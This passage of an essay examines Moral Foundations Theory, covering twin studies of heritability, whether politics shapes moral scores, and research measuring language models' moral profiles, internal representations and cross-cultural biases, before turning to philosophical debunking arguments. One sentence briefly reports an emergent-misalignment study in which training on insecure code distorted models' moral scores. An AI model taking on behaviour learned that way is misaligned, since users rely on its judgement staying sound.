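According to a general learning account, children learn morals much as they learn table manners, from what the adults around them reward, punish and display. Both this account and MFT predict that the Hindu girl and the American girl will grow up different. Both can also explain why concerns about fairness and rank appear nearly everywhere, because children everywhere have to share things and deal with people stronger than they are.

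The softened claim can still be tested against the general learning account. If children are prepared for some moral concerns, they should learn those from fewer examples and give them up less easily than other rules that adults teach just as often and with as much feeling. The general learning account predicts no such difference.

The evidence that Graham and colleagues offer for morality is much less controlled than the monkey experiment. Besides their example of revenge and love of one's enemies, they argue that if all moral ideas were equally learnable, groups could invent utopian moralities, such as "from each according to his ability, to each according to his need", and pass them on to their children. But loving an enemy and working for strangers require sacrifice, while revenge can be useful and satisfying. A child with ordinary self-interest and no moral preparation would resist the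 same lessons. Teaching children a contamination rule and an arbitrary one would be a fairer test, provided that both rules required equally little sacrifice. Evidence from infants, who have had less time to learn, also helps, but it is stronger for fairness than for purity.

Mathematical models can show whether evolution could have preserved the foundations. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* treats each foundation as a change in how players value the outcomes of a two-player game where each player chooses between two actions. A preference is evolutionarily stable if a population that has it can resist invasion by a few individuals with a different one. All five foundations were stable and distinguishable from each other. But a smaller set was enough to describe every stable preference, so the model doesn't explain why evolution would have produced all five. People might also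 have learned these preferences, even if evolution could have preserved them.

### Heritability

Twin studies look like a more direct test of innateness. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins give more similar answers, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. The simplest formula is:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

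If the care scores of identical twins correlate at 0.50 and those of fraternal twins at 0.30, heritability is 0.40, meaning that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in scores. The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins in ways that affect their morals.

Heritability concerns differences between people, whereas MFT's nativism concerns what they share. Almost everyone is born with two eyes, and most people with only one eye lost the other through injury or illness. The heritability of the number of eyes is therefore close to zero, although having two is innate. If everyone inherited the same first draft, and only upbringing made people differ, moral foundations scores would have no heritability either. High heritability would not confirm the theory, since twin studies also find genetic influences on political attitudes,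 and nobody thinks evolution prepared people for particular political parties.

Even so, both sides accepted heritability as a test. In a paper published online in 2016, the political scientist Kevin Smith and colleagues reasoned that if innate moral foundations give rise to political attitudes, the foundations should be heritable and stable, and changes in them should predict later changes in political attitudes. They surveyed Australian twins around 2008 and again around 2010. The twins' moral foundations scores varied considerably between the surveys, changes in the scores explained little about changes in political attitudes, and there was little sign that the foundations were heritable.

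In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, Haidt praised the design but rejected the conclusions. He reviewed an earlier version of the paper for another journal in 2014 and published that review on his blog in April 2016. His main objection was that the first survey had only two questions per foundation. Three of the ten were among the worst of the 40 questions that he and his colleagues had originally tried, and they had since dropped all three. He used old data from 28,596 people who had answered all 40 questions to check how much this mattered.

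| Questions per foundation | Average alpha | Average correlation with political ideology, ignoring its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Six (MFQ-1) | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Four (short form) | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Two (first twin survey) | 0.53 | 0.29 |

Even if people's moral concerns were perfectly stable, the highest correlation to expect between two surveys of them would be the square root of the product of the surveys' reliabilities. The second twin survey used the short form, so the maximum is √(0.53 × 0.71), or about 0.61. Smith and colleagues measured political ideology with 23 questions, which probably gave it a much higher maximum. Ideology would therefore have looked more stable even if people's morals had not changed at all.

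Smith and colleagues defended their two-question scales by showing, in other data, that the scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with scores from the four-question versions. But the four-question versions included the same two questions, and Haidt still got a correlation of 0.74 when he replaced the answers with random digits. The weakest scale was therefore no better than chance by this test, although the strongest, at 0.88, was clearly better.

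The twins' own answers gave higher alphas than Haidt's data did. He suspects this is because all ten questions asked how relevant something is to moral decisions, and some people call everything relevant. In his data, the 20 relevance questions had an alpha of 0.85 across all five foundations, against 0.73 for the 20 agreement questions. The gap was wider in a nationally representative American sample that took the short form, at 0.89 against 0.70. This makes his explanation plausible. He was right that the study could not establish that moral foundations are unstable or that they aren't heritable, but it also didn't establish that they are stable or heritable.

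### Later twin studies

Smith and Hatemi (2020), in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, reanalysed the questionnaire answers in ways that deliberately favoured heritability. For example, they removed questions on which fraternal twins were at least as similar as identical twins. They also gave twins moral dilemmas in which someone can harm one person to save others, and found consistent evidence of heritability in their responses to these.

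Zakharin and Bates (2022) found that moral foundations were much more heritable. They combined two twin samples with 2,020 participants and estimated the heritability of what several scales have in common, which removes much of the random error in each scale.

| What researchers measured | Heritability |
|---|---|
| Ten-question scale, Smith and Hatemi's reanalysis | 12–14% |
| 20-question short form, Smith and Hatemi's reanalysis | 23–24% |
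| Individualizing foundations, Zakharin and Bates | 49% |
| Binding foundations, Zakharin and Bates | 66% |

The estimates rise as measurement improves, as Haidt's criticism implies they should. However, Smith and Hatemi found that a model without any genetic influence fitted their data just as well, even after they had biased the analysis towards finding a genetic influence.

Zakharin and Bates's results support the two broad groups of foundations better than five separate foundations. In their abstract, they report separate genetic influences on care, fairness and purity, but none on loyalty or authority. They suggest that people may learn the distinction between loyalty and authority entirely from experience. They consider it equally plausible that their short questionnaires and limited sample could not detect the genetic difference.

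Researchers who surveyed 273 pairs of German twins found a different pattern. Genes accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in care and 44 per cent in fairness, but differences in loyalty and authority came mainly from the environment. These figures are imprecise because only 102 of the pairs were identical. Heritability can also differ between populations, because it depends on how much people's upbringings differ. Still, the two studies disagree widely on the binding foundations, with heritability at 66 per cent in one and almost zero for two of the three in the other. Genes very probably influence some differences in moral judgement, but the evidence about individual foundations is still too inconsistent to rely on.

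More recent work has studied moral attitudes other than the foundations. In 2025, PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reported on a study by Bates's group of utilitarian attitudes among Australian twins. Heritability was 58 per cent for caring impartially about everyone's well-being and 42 per cent for accepting harm to some people for a greater good. Growing up in the same household made little difference. This adds to the evidence that moral attitudes in general are heritable, but the study did not measure loyalty, authority or purity.

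### Politics and moral scores

MFT usually explains people's politics by their moral intuitions, so someone who cares a lot about loyalty and authority would be drawn to conservative politics. But people might also choose a side first, because of their family or friends, and then adopt its moral views. A meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues (2021) pools studies of how moral foundations relate to political orientation, which makes the size of the relationship clearer but can't show whether the moral views or the politics came first.

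Surveys that return to the same people can help. Researchers can fit two equations:

later authority score = a × earlier authority score + b × earlier ideology

later ideology = c × earlier ideology + d × earlier authority score

In *Ideology Justifies Morality*, Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) used three sets of survey data from two countries to test whether ideology predicts later moral scores better than moral scores predict later ideology. They note that earlier researchers on both sides had mostly assumed the direction of cause. They found consistent evidence that political attitudes are stable, and "some evidence" that these attitudes predict moral foundations better than the reverse.

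Poor measurement can produce this result by itself. Suppose that nobody's morals or politics change between two surveys, and that respect for authority and conservatism have a true correlation of 0.6. If the authority scale has a reliability of 0.5 and the ideology scale 0.9, b would be 0.24 and d would be 0.05. Ideology would appear nearly five times as influential as respect for authority, even though neither had affected the other. Because the earlier authority score measures people's respect for authority poorly, their ideology provides some of the missing information and so helps predict the later score.

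Hatemi and colleagues knew of this criticism and found no evidence that faulty measurement explained the earlier results. That makes their conclusion harder to dismiss than that of the original twin study. But they write cautiously about the direction of cause, and Haidt offers another explanation for the imbalance, which is that ideology is a public identity that friends and community help maintain. A liberal who comes to value authority more after having children may go on calling herself a liberal for years, so a real change in her morals would not show up in her later ideology.

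Something else could also shape both people's moral answers and their politics. Other psychologists found that people who scored high on the binding foundations tended to have a stronger need to reduce uncertainty and threat, while concern for care and fairness was associated with empathy. A frightening period, such as a war or a crime wave, might therefore change both together.

Experiments give clearer evidence that politics affects the answers. When Voelkel and Brandt changed the groups in the questions, both liberals and conservatives endorsed the foundations more if the acts concerned people on their own side. Because the experiment compared answers to different wordings, its result doesn't depend on anyone's morals changing over time. A score therefore partly reflects whom people have in mind. They may still have lasting moral concerns, since someone can value loyalty all their life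 and give different answers about loyalty to a union and loyalty to an army.

### What a profile records

Haidt concedes that many items in the questionnaire measure attitudes that people have built on top of the foundations, and "do not measure the foundations themselves". On this view, people can change their moral and political identities without any change in the foundations, so unstable scores don't refute the claim that the foundations are innate. But an AI company that uses a moral profile is using the scores, and it can't claim that they are permanent because the foundations might be.

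How much the instability matters depends on its cause. If it is random error, it mostly affects individual scores. Suppose scores on a six-question scale have a standard deviation of one point and an alpha of 0.74. One person's score will typically be off by √(1 − 0.74), or about half a point, which is a lot for a chatbot that adapts to each user. In the average of 1,000 people, these errors nearly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of less than 0.02 points.

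Political shifts don't cancel out, because they move many people in the same direction. Suppose a company surveys a country just after a conservative party has won an election. Conservatives may agree more strongly that citizens should obey the authorities, because the authorities are now on their side, and liberals may agree less. The company trains its chatbot to give conservative users advice that fits their high authority scores. Four years later the government changes and people's answers change with it, but the chatbot still advises conservatives to defer to officials whom many of them now distrust, because its makers mistook a temporary political alignment for a moral outlook.

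A larger sample would only measure that alignment more precisely. The company would learn more by surveying the same people before and after a change of government, and by asking about obedience to several kinds of authority, such as parents, judges and ministers of either party. If conservatives gave parents and judges the same high ratings both times and changed only their ratings for ministers, the company could train the chatbot on the ratings for parents and judges and leave out those for ministers.

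## What language models score on the same tests

A company that knows its users' moral profile still needs to know its chatbot's, and the obvious way to measure it is to give the chatbot the same test. Researchers have been doing this since 2022. Most have found that models put more weight on care and fairness, relative to the other foundations, than people do. The size of this difference is hard to determine because a model's scores also depend on the test, the wording and the language.

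### Giving a model the test

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Peter Kirgis tested language models with the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Each prompt describes one scene, such as a girl laughing at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. The model rates how wrong this is from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). It must give the number first and can add a comment below it.

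Each scene goes to the model in a separate request, so its answer to one scene can't affect its answer to the next. Some models also can't answer a whole questionnaire at once. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), three Qwen models gave no usable answers when they received the questions in one batch.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, because there is some randomness in how it picks words. Researchers can ask several times and take the average. If the provider discloses the probability of each possible answer, they can also calculate an expected rating from a single request:

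expected rating = sum of (each rating × its probability)

Kirgis calculated expected ratings for xAI's models and most of OpenAI's by weighting the three most likely answers by their probabilities. If a rating of 2 has a probability of 0.6, 3 has 0.3 and 1 has 0.1, the expected rating is 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.2. The published formula doesn't rescale the three probabilities to add up to 1, so it can slightly understate a rating. Kirgis averaged ten answers for the other models.

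The last step is to compare the model with people, one foundation at a time:

gap = sum of (model's rating − average human rating) ÷ number of scenes

Suppose people's average ratings for three loyalty scenes are 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5, and a model's ratings are 2, 1 and 1. The differences are −0.5, −1.0 and −0.5. The gap is their average, −0.67, which means the model rates disloyalty as less wrong than people do.

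### Twenty-one models and an American baseline

In the earliest of these studies, Fraser and colleagues (2022) tested Delphi, a model built to give moral verdicts. Abdulhai and colleagues (2023) tested general-purpose language models and found high scores on care and fairness. Ji and colleagues (2024) combined the questionnaire and the vignettes into a benchmark that measures how far a model's answers are from people's.

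Kirgis compared 21 models from six companies, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the Americans who had rated the same 116 scenes for Clifford and colleagues. The models ranked the foundations by severity in roughly the same order as the Americans. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less wrong. The models therefore weren't simply stricter or more lenient than people.

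In some scenes, a person only breaks a convention, for example by refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Most models rated these scenes at about zero. Only Meta's models and xAI's Grok rated them at least as severely as people did.

The gap was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which AI companies train into their models. This explanation fits only some of the loyalty scenes, several of which appear in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). It may fit the employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year, since he may be telling the truth, but it doesn't fit the coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team, because that scene doesn't involve honesty.

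Other scenes are about disloyalty to the United States, such as one in which the US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. Americans rated that scene. Given Voelkel and Brandt's results, part of the loyalty gap may be the difference between an insider and an outsider.

Kirgis concludes that more capable models are further from the human average. The evidence is a two-dimensional map that reduces each model's ratings to a point. The larger and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are mostly further from the human point than the older ones, in the direction of less loyalty and authority and more care, fairness and liberty. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI are closer to the human point.

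This is weak evidence for a trend because it relies on distances read off a plot, without a separate measure of capability. The appendix also describes a dataset of 16 sets of answers to 100 questions, while the main text describes 21 models and 116 scenes. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites Abdulhai and colleagues as reporting the opposite trend, with larger models matching people's moral and political values more closely.

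Kirgis calls the results preliminary because the study used few questions, few answers per model and only one sample of people. Models from the same company tended to have similar profiles, which suggests that the profiles come from the training companies do after a model's initial training on text, though the study wasn't designed to identify causes. The study compared the models with the average American, not with liberals, so it shows that the models lean towards the liberal profile but not how closely they match it.

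### Newer models

Companies have since replaced all 21 models with newer ones. The same pattern appears in some but not all of the 2026 results.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 all scored higher on care and fairness than on authority and purity. The Norwegian study compared the MFQ-1 scores of small, downloadable models with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Google's Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness, compared with Norwegian averages of 26.7 and 27.0, but its loyalty, authority and purity scores were close to the Norwegians'. One Qwen3 model scored 26.7 on purity, well above the Norwegian average of 20.0. A purity score that is low relative to Americans could therefore be average or high relative to a more secular population, and a company that serves both countries can't match both populations with one default.

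Results can also differ depending on whether a model rates acts or chooses between them. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) tested ten more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by having them choose between pairs of acts. It scored the acts with Elo ratings, which rank chess players by whom they beat. Purity had the lowest average in all ten models and authority had the highest in eight.

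| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Elo, ten models | 994 | 1,005 | 1,009 | 1,019 | 972 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 47-point gap between authority and purity means that the higher-scoring one wins about 57 per cent of the time, so the foundation made only a modest difference. Care is near the middle, without the clear priority it has in the ratings. These averages also depend on how serious the acts for each foundation were, the same problem Gray and Keeney found in studies of people. Models that generally rate harm severely might still choose differently between a mild harm and a serious act of disrespect.

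### How consistent the scores are

A model's moral profile is useful only if repeating the test gives roughly the same result. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots five times each on 90 vignettes. They measured stability with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if a model rates every vignette the same way each time and close to 0 if its ratings on one occasion don't help predict its ratings on the next.

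| Chatbot | Stability, all scenes | Stability, loyalty scenes | Individualizing minus binding, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Claude | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Grok 3 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V-3 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Mistral | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The chatbots were fairly stable overall but much less so on loyalty. A low stability figure doesn't necessarily mean the ratings changed much. If a model rates all the loyalty scenes about equally, small fluctuations are enough to change their order. The instructions told the chatbots that their answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, which may have made them look more stable than they would be in ordinary use.

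All six models condemned violations of the individualizing foundations more than violations of the binding ones. The last column isn't evidence of a bias, because Oliver and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, who may also find the loyalty scenes milder.

Different tests can give the same model different profiles. Oliver and colleagues report that Nunes and colleagues (2024) found that models' scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire did not correlate with their scores on the vignettes. For example, a model might rate loyalty as important but rate disloyal acts as only slightly wrong. Ji and colleagues found that neither the questionnaire scores nor the vignette scores predicted which of two moral statements a model would choose.

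People's profiles also depend partly on the test, as De Buck and Pauwels's students showed. Some difference is expected, because the questionnaire covers general principles and the vignettes cover particular acts. But the students' scores on their two tests were still correlated. If a chatbot's scores on different tests aren't correlated, its company won't know which profile to compare with its users' profiles.

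Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of this comparison on current models, but the results above give some reason to think the problem persists. On the questionnaire, Gemma 4 scored close to Norwegians on the binding foundations, whereas on the vignettes most models scored below Americans. This is only weak evidence, because the two results involved different models and different people.

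Small changes in how a test is presented also affect a model's scores. The Norwegian study ran its questionnaire forwards and in reverse, and the distance between the model and people was quite different in the two runs. The study reported the midpoint because there was no way to tell which run was closer to the model's real profile.

*Value Entanglement* (2026) found that many models with 4 to 72 billion parameters rated sentences as morally worse when the grammar was worse. The effect appeared largely in models that anyone can download, not in proprietary ones. It could distort comparisons between languages, because an awkward translation of a scene might lead a model to rate the behaviour as worse.

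In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), among them Kurt Gray, found that simple changes to the prompt made models less sensitive to wording and better at reproducing the full range of people's answers, including on 144 moral scenarios from a US-representative dataset. Some of the instability in earlier studies may therefore come from how researchers prompted the models. Researchers can change their own prompts, but they can't control how a chatbot's users word their questions.

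A model's profile can also change for reasons unrelated to the test. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' scores change when they play a character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found that after training on insecure code, most of the models it tested gave high scores to nearly everything, so the differences between foundations shrank.

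### Other languages and other countries

If a user writes in Arabic, a chatbot might give answers closer to those of Arabic speakers. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, tested this by giving MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, with 100 runs each. The scores varied with the language. However, 100 runs of one model don't represent 100 people, and they measure the model's average so precisely that even a trivial difference between languages can be statistically significant. Aksoy also grouped the languages into WEIRD and non-WEIRD, questionably counting Russian as WEIRD. Nor does a language correspond to a single culture, since Spanish is the language of both Spain and Ecuador.

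A model's answers can vary between languages without reflecting the people who speak them. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one multilingual model with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two large international surveys that don't use MFT. The model's answers changed with the language, but the changes didn't match the differences between countries, and the answers were closest to those of WEIRD countries. Building a model outside the West doesn't seem to prevent this. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested Chinese models with MFQ-2 and the World Values Survey and concluded that American values persist in them.

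All these studies measure models' default judgements, but models may be better at working out what other people think. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer MFQ-2. They repeated every question ten times and compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people. Two of the researchers, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari, had helped develop the questionnaire.

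The models overestimated moral concern in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Zewail and colleagues found similar errors with Meta's and Google's models, and with a different questionnaire based on morality-as-cooperation. They also surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and asked the models the questions in those languages. The models still underestimated moral concern in non-Western countries.

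To measure the overall error for a country, the researchers combined the errors on all six foundations:

distance = √(sum of the squared errors on the six foundations)

This measure counts every error, including those that come from how readily people agree with statements. If people in one country score half a point higher on every foundation than a model predicts, the distance is √(6 × 0.5²), or 1.22, even though the predictions get the relative importance of the foundations exactly right. If Egyptians' high scores come partly from a readiness to choose 5, a model that didn't account for this would seem to underestimate their moral concern, even if its only error was in predicting how they use the response scale.

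A general readiness to agree can't be the whole explanation, because it would push both errors in the same direction, and the models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. The models very probably misjudge how much purity matters to people in many countries. For a chatbot that advises a religious family in Morocco, this error is more serious than a general underestimate, because it changes which considerations come first in its advice.

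Models newer than GPT-4o may do better, but greater size alone may not be enough. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 19 cultural contexts and found that models understated the differences between cultures, and that larger models did not consistently do better.

Models can give loyalty more weight, depending on the question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave models dilemmas about whether to report someone, varying how close the relationship was and how serious the matter was. The models used more language about loyalty in their reasoning when they predicted what people would do than when they said what was right or chose for themselves. A chatbot could therefore predict that the student will keep her sister's secret and still advise her to reveal it. Its low loyalty score comes at least partly from how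 it weighs loyalty, rather than from ignorance of how much loyalty matters to people.

### Whether the categories exist inside models

Models can recognize the foundations in text. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, had Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick label over 100,000 tweets, news passages and Reddit comments. The models missed about 19 per cent of the moral content, while human annotators missed 53 per cent. The models' false alarm rate was higher, at 16 per cent compared with 10 per cent for the humans. The models were about 82 per cent accurate on loyalty and 85 per cent on care, so a failure to notice disloyalty is unlikely to be why models rate it leniently.

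But a model could sort text into five categories on request without using those categories for anything else. Researchers therefore also study a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while it processes a text. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, did this with linear probes, simple classifiers that take the activations as input.

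1. Give the model 32 pairs of sentences for one foundation. One sentence in each pair expresses a moral concern, and the other is neutral but similar in length, structure and topic.
2. At one layer of the model, record the activations for each sentence and average them over its words. In the smallest model, this gives 2,048 numbers per sentence.
3. Find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum, plus a constant, is positive for the moral sentences and negative for the neutral ones.
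4. Treat the 2,048 weights as an arrow in a space with 2,048 dimensions, and repeat the process for the other foundations.
5. Compare two arrows by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

If the arrows all pointed the same way, the model would represent only that a text is moral, and if they were all at right angles, it would represent the foundations as unrelated. Reblitz-Richardson tested the original five foundations and liberty on three models from the research institute Ai2. The models have between 1.5 and 7.3 billion parameters and were not trained as chatbots.

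In the smallest model, every probe classified all its test sentences correctly in at least one layer, though each test had only 16. The average cosine between the directions for two foundations was 0.26, so they were distinct but related. For six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, the average was only 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something that the non-moral ones don't. It could be morality or emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal involve both, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate the two explanations.

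The probes gave no sign of the division between individualizing and binding foundations, but the test was too small to rule it out. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. Even if MFT's division had fitted the probe results best, chance would produce that result one time in ten, and researchers usually want less than one in twenty. In the smallest model, MFT's division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten. The most common pairing was care with purity, in 10 of 16 layers. The division is also missing in most of the countries where Atari and colleagues looked for it, so failing to find it in a model doesn't show that the model's moral categories are unlike people's.

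*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found a different arrangement. In all 14 of its models, loyalty and authority had nearly the same direction, and in 12 of them purity was distinct from the other foundations. Ravi Iyer's doubt about whether loyalty and authority are worth separating seems to apply to these models too. But the two studies got different results for purity, which suggests the arrangement depends on the models or the sentences researchers use.

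One of Reblitz-Richardson's own checks suggests that the directions depend on the sentences used to calculate them. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated the 7.3-billion-parameter model's directions from 30 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. The old and new directions for the same foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 for authority and at most 0.21 for any foundation. By the same method, directions for different foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 when all were calculated from the original sentences. Five vignettes per foundation is very few, so much of the mismatch may be noise. Still, a researcher who finds "the authority direction" in a model with one set of sentences can't assume that another set would give the same direction.

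Reblitz-Richardson also built probes for dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as one about a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more pain. On average, the directions for a dilemma's two foundations accounted for about 12 per cent of the dilemma's own direction, compared with 4 per cent for pairs of unrelated foundations. Part of the remainder is probably style, since the dilemmas read like stories and the other sentences like plain statements. But if even a fraction of it concerns the conflict itself, a model's separate scores for care and loyalty would be of little use in predicting how it will answer the student, who is asking which of the two should give way.

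## Whether an intuition's existence is a reason to honour it

Even good evidence that a company's chatbot gives purity and authority less weight than its users do isn't by itself a reason to change the chatbot. Graham and colleagues call MFT "descriptive, not normative", so anyone who uses the theory to decide how an AI system should behave has to add a moral claim of their own.

### The missing premise

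In its simplest form, the argument for giving these intuitions weight has one premise:

1. Many people have moral intuitions about purity and authority.
2. Therefore, an AI system should give weight to purity and authority.

A fact about what people feel does not entail a conclusion about what an AI system ought to do. The argument needs a further premise: if many people have a moral intuition, an AI system should give it weight. But that premise would also justify giving weight to prejudice. At various times many people have felt that foreigners are dirty, and a chatbot that gave this feeling even a little weight would be somewhat racist.

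Showing that the intuitions are innate wouldn't give us a reason to honour them. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Peter Singer (2005) points out that evolution can explain much of ordinary morality without justifying any of it. He illustrates this with Darwin's remark to a friend that a Manchester newspaper had credited him with proving that might is right.

MFT's opponents face the same gap. Even if Gray is right that people condemn only what seems harmful, it doesn't follow that only harm matters. And even if people have several kinds of moral concern, the writer Sam Harris could still be right that only human welfare ought to count. Harris argues that people object to desecrating a Qur'an because they expect it to cause harm, in this world or the next, and that without this mistaken belief there would be nothing wrong with it. Graham and colleagues reply that reducing everything to harm describes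 morality poorly, which may be true, but Harris's claim is about what should matter.

The missing premise is a reason why an intuition deserves weight. The intuition might be evidence about what is right, it might deserve respect as somebody's conviction whether or not it is true, or it might be something a system needs to know about people to help them. These answers would lead a chatbot to behave differently.

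### Intuitions as evidence

The philosopher John Rawls treated moral judgements somewhat as scientists treat observations. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described a method called reflective equilibrium:

1. Start with considered judgements, the ones people still hold after calm thought.
2. Look for a plausible theory that fits them.
3. Where the theory and a judgement conflict, change one or the other.
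4. Repeat until the two agree.

The principle that an act is wrong only if it hurts a living person conflicts with the Brahmins' judgement that a son should not eat chicken just after his father's death. Somebody using the method could widen the principle to include duties to the dead, or drop the judgement, perhaps because they don't believe the meal can affect the father's soul. Purity intuitions have some weight at the start, but they can lose it.

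A moral profile is not a set of considered judgements, though, and it may not be a set of intuitions either. Graham (2010) measured people's automatic reactions with reaction-time tasks and recordings of brain activity. Liberals reacted more strongly to loyalty, authority and purity than their stated opinions suggested. They seemed unaware of this, since liberals told to answer the questionnaire from the gut said their answers matched their considered opinions. In an earlier study by Skitka and colleagues, tired or distracted liberals blamed victims about as much as conservatives did. A company that wants to honour intuitions would have to decide whether to follow a liberal's first reaction or the opinion that replaces it. Reflective equilibrium favours the opinion, if the liberal has thought about it.

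Singer rejects the comparison with science. Scientists have to explain their observations or explain what went wrong with them. A moral theory is about what people ought to do, and it could be the best one available even if it contradicted every common intuition. Many people's views on suicide and euthanasia, for example, may come from growing up in societies that Christianity shaped for nearly two thousand years. That would explain why people hold those views, but it isn't a reason to agree with them.

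Defenders of Rawls can reply with "wide" reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher Norman Daniels developed. It also includes arguments about where intuitions come from, so it can include Singer's own doubts. Singer doesn't object to this version, but he thinks it is nearly empty because it lets people throw out any judgement they like. That is a little unfair, since the method still requires a reason for each change, but he is right that it guarantees no weight to any particular intuition. A company that used it would start with its users' moral profile and might end up far from it.

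### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by explaining why people would hold it even if it were false. Singer's draws on the psychologist Joshua Greene's work on moral judgments about runaway trolleys. Most people approve of diverting a trolley that is about to kill five people onto a side track where it will kill one, but most disapprove of pushing a very large stranger off a footbridge into its path, even when that is the only way to save the five.

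Philosophers have struggled to find a principle that justifies the difference. One candidate is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means to save the others. But most people also approve of diverting the trolley onto a loop of track where the stranger's body will stop it, and that uses him as a means too.

Greene suspected that people have a stronger emotional reaction to pushing someone. Brain scans fitted this idea, because areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" violations like the push. The few people who approved of such acts also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the data and found that the difference in response times came from a few of the dilemmas, so the response-time evidence is weak.

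Singer adds an evolutionary explanation and draws a moral conclusion:

1. Our ancestors could kill only at close range, so people evolved an emotional response to close-range violence and none to throwing a switch.
2. It makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.
3. So the stronger reaction to pushing is not evidence that pushing is worse.

The second step is a moral claim, and Singer acknowledges that no brain scan could establish it. Someone who thinks that laying hands on a person is worse than redirecting a threat will reject that claim.

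The argument looks even more convincing when applied to purity. If disgust evolved to protect people from infection and now responds to healthy immigrants, feeling it is not evidence that the immigrants have done anything wrong. Similarly, if deference evolved because it helped people get on with their superiors, feeling it is not evidence that a superior deserves to be obeyed.

But according to MFT, care and fairness evolved too. Singer himself traces fairness to animals such as monkeys, which pick parasites off each other and may attack a partner who doesn't return the favour. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit an intuition, it would discredit all five foundations.

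Singer accepts much of this. He would keep only the judgements that have a rational basis, such as Henry Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good matters no more than another's. He argues that evolution could not have produced this axiom, because natural selection hardly favours concern for strangers as such. A chatbot that followed it strictly would tell a parent to spend a daughter's birthday money on someone else's malaria treatment. Hardly anyone's moral profile matches such a strict rule, so debunking arguments do not support the high care and fairness scores that many language models get.

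It is also doubtful that Singer can do without ordinary intuitions. *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) points out that his argument for famine relief depends on the judgement that a man should save a drowning child even if his suit gets muddy. Many readers accept the principle behind the argument because of this example, though Singer could say that the example only illustrates the principle.

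*The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* cites work by Woodward and Allman that defends emotional intuitions as harmless short-cuts. But a short-cut that is reliable in one situation can mislead in another. Disgust helps people avoid rotten meat, but it is a bad guide to foreigners. Deferring to a surgeon makes more sense during an operation than on questions about marriage. Care leads people to help the child in front of them but also to neglect thousands of children they can't see. On this view, debunking arguments count against particular uses of an intuition, and no foundation is trustworthy or untrustworthy as a whole. A score for purity or care averages over both the good and the bad uses.

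### Respect for convictions

Someone could think a Brahmin is mistaken about his father's soul and still think it wrong to trick him into eating chicken. Gabriel's search for principles that people can accept despite their disagreements starts from a similar concern for people with different beliefs. If the Brahmin asks a chatbot to plan meals for the mourning period, the chatbot should leave out meat, and it doesn't need an opinion about the afterlife to do so.

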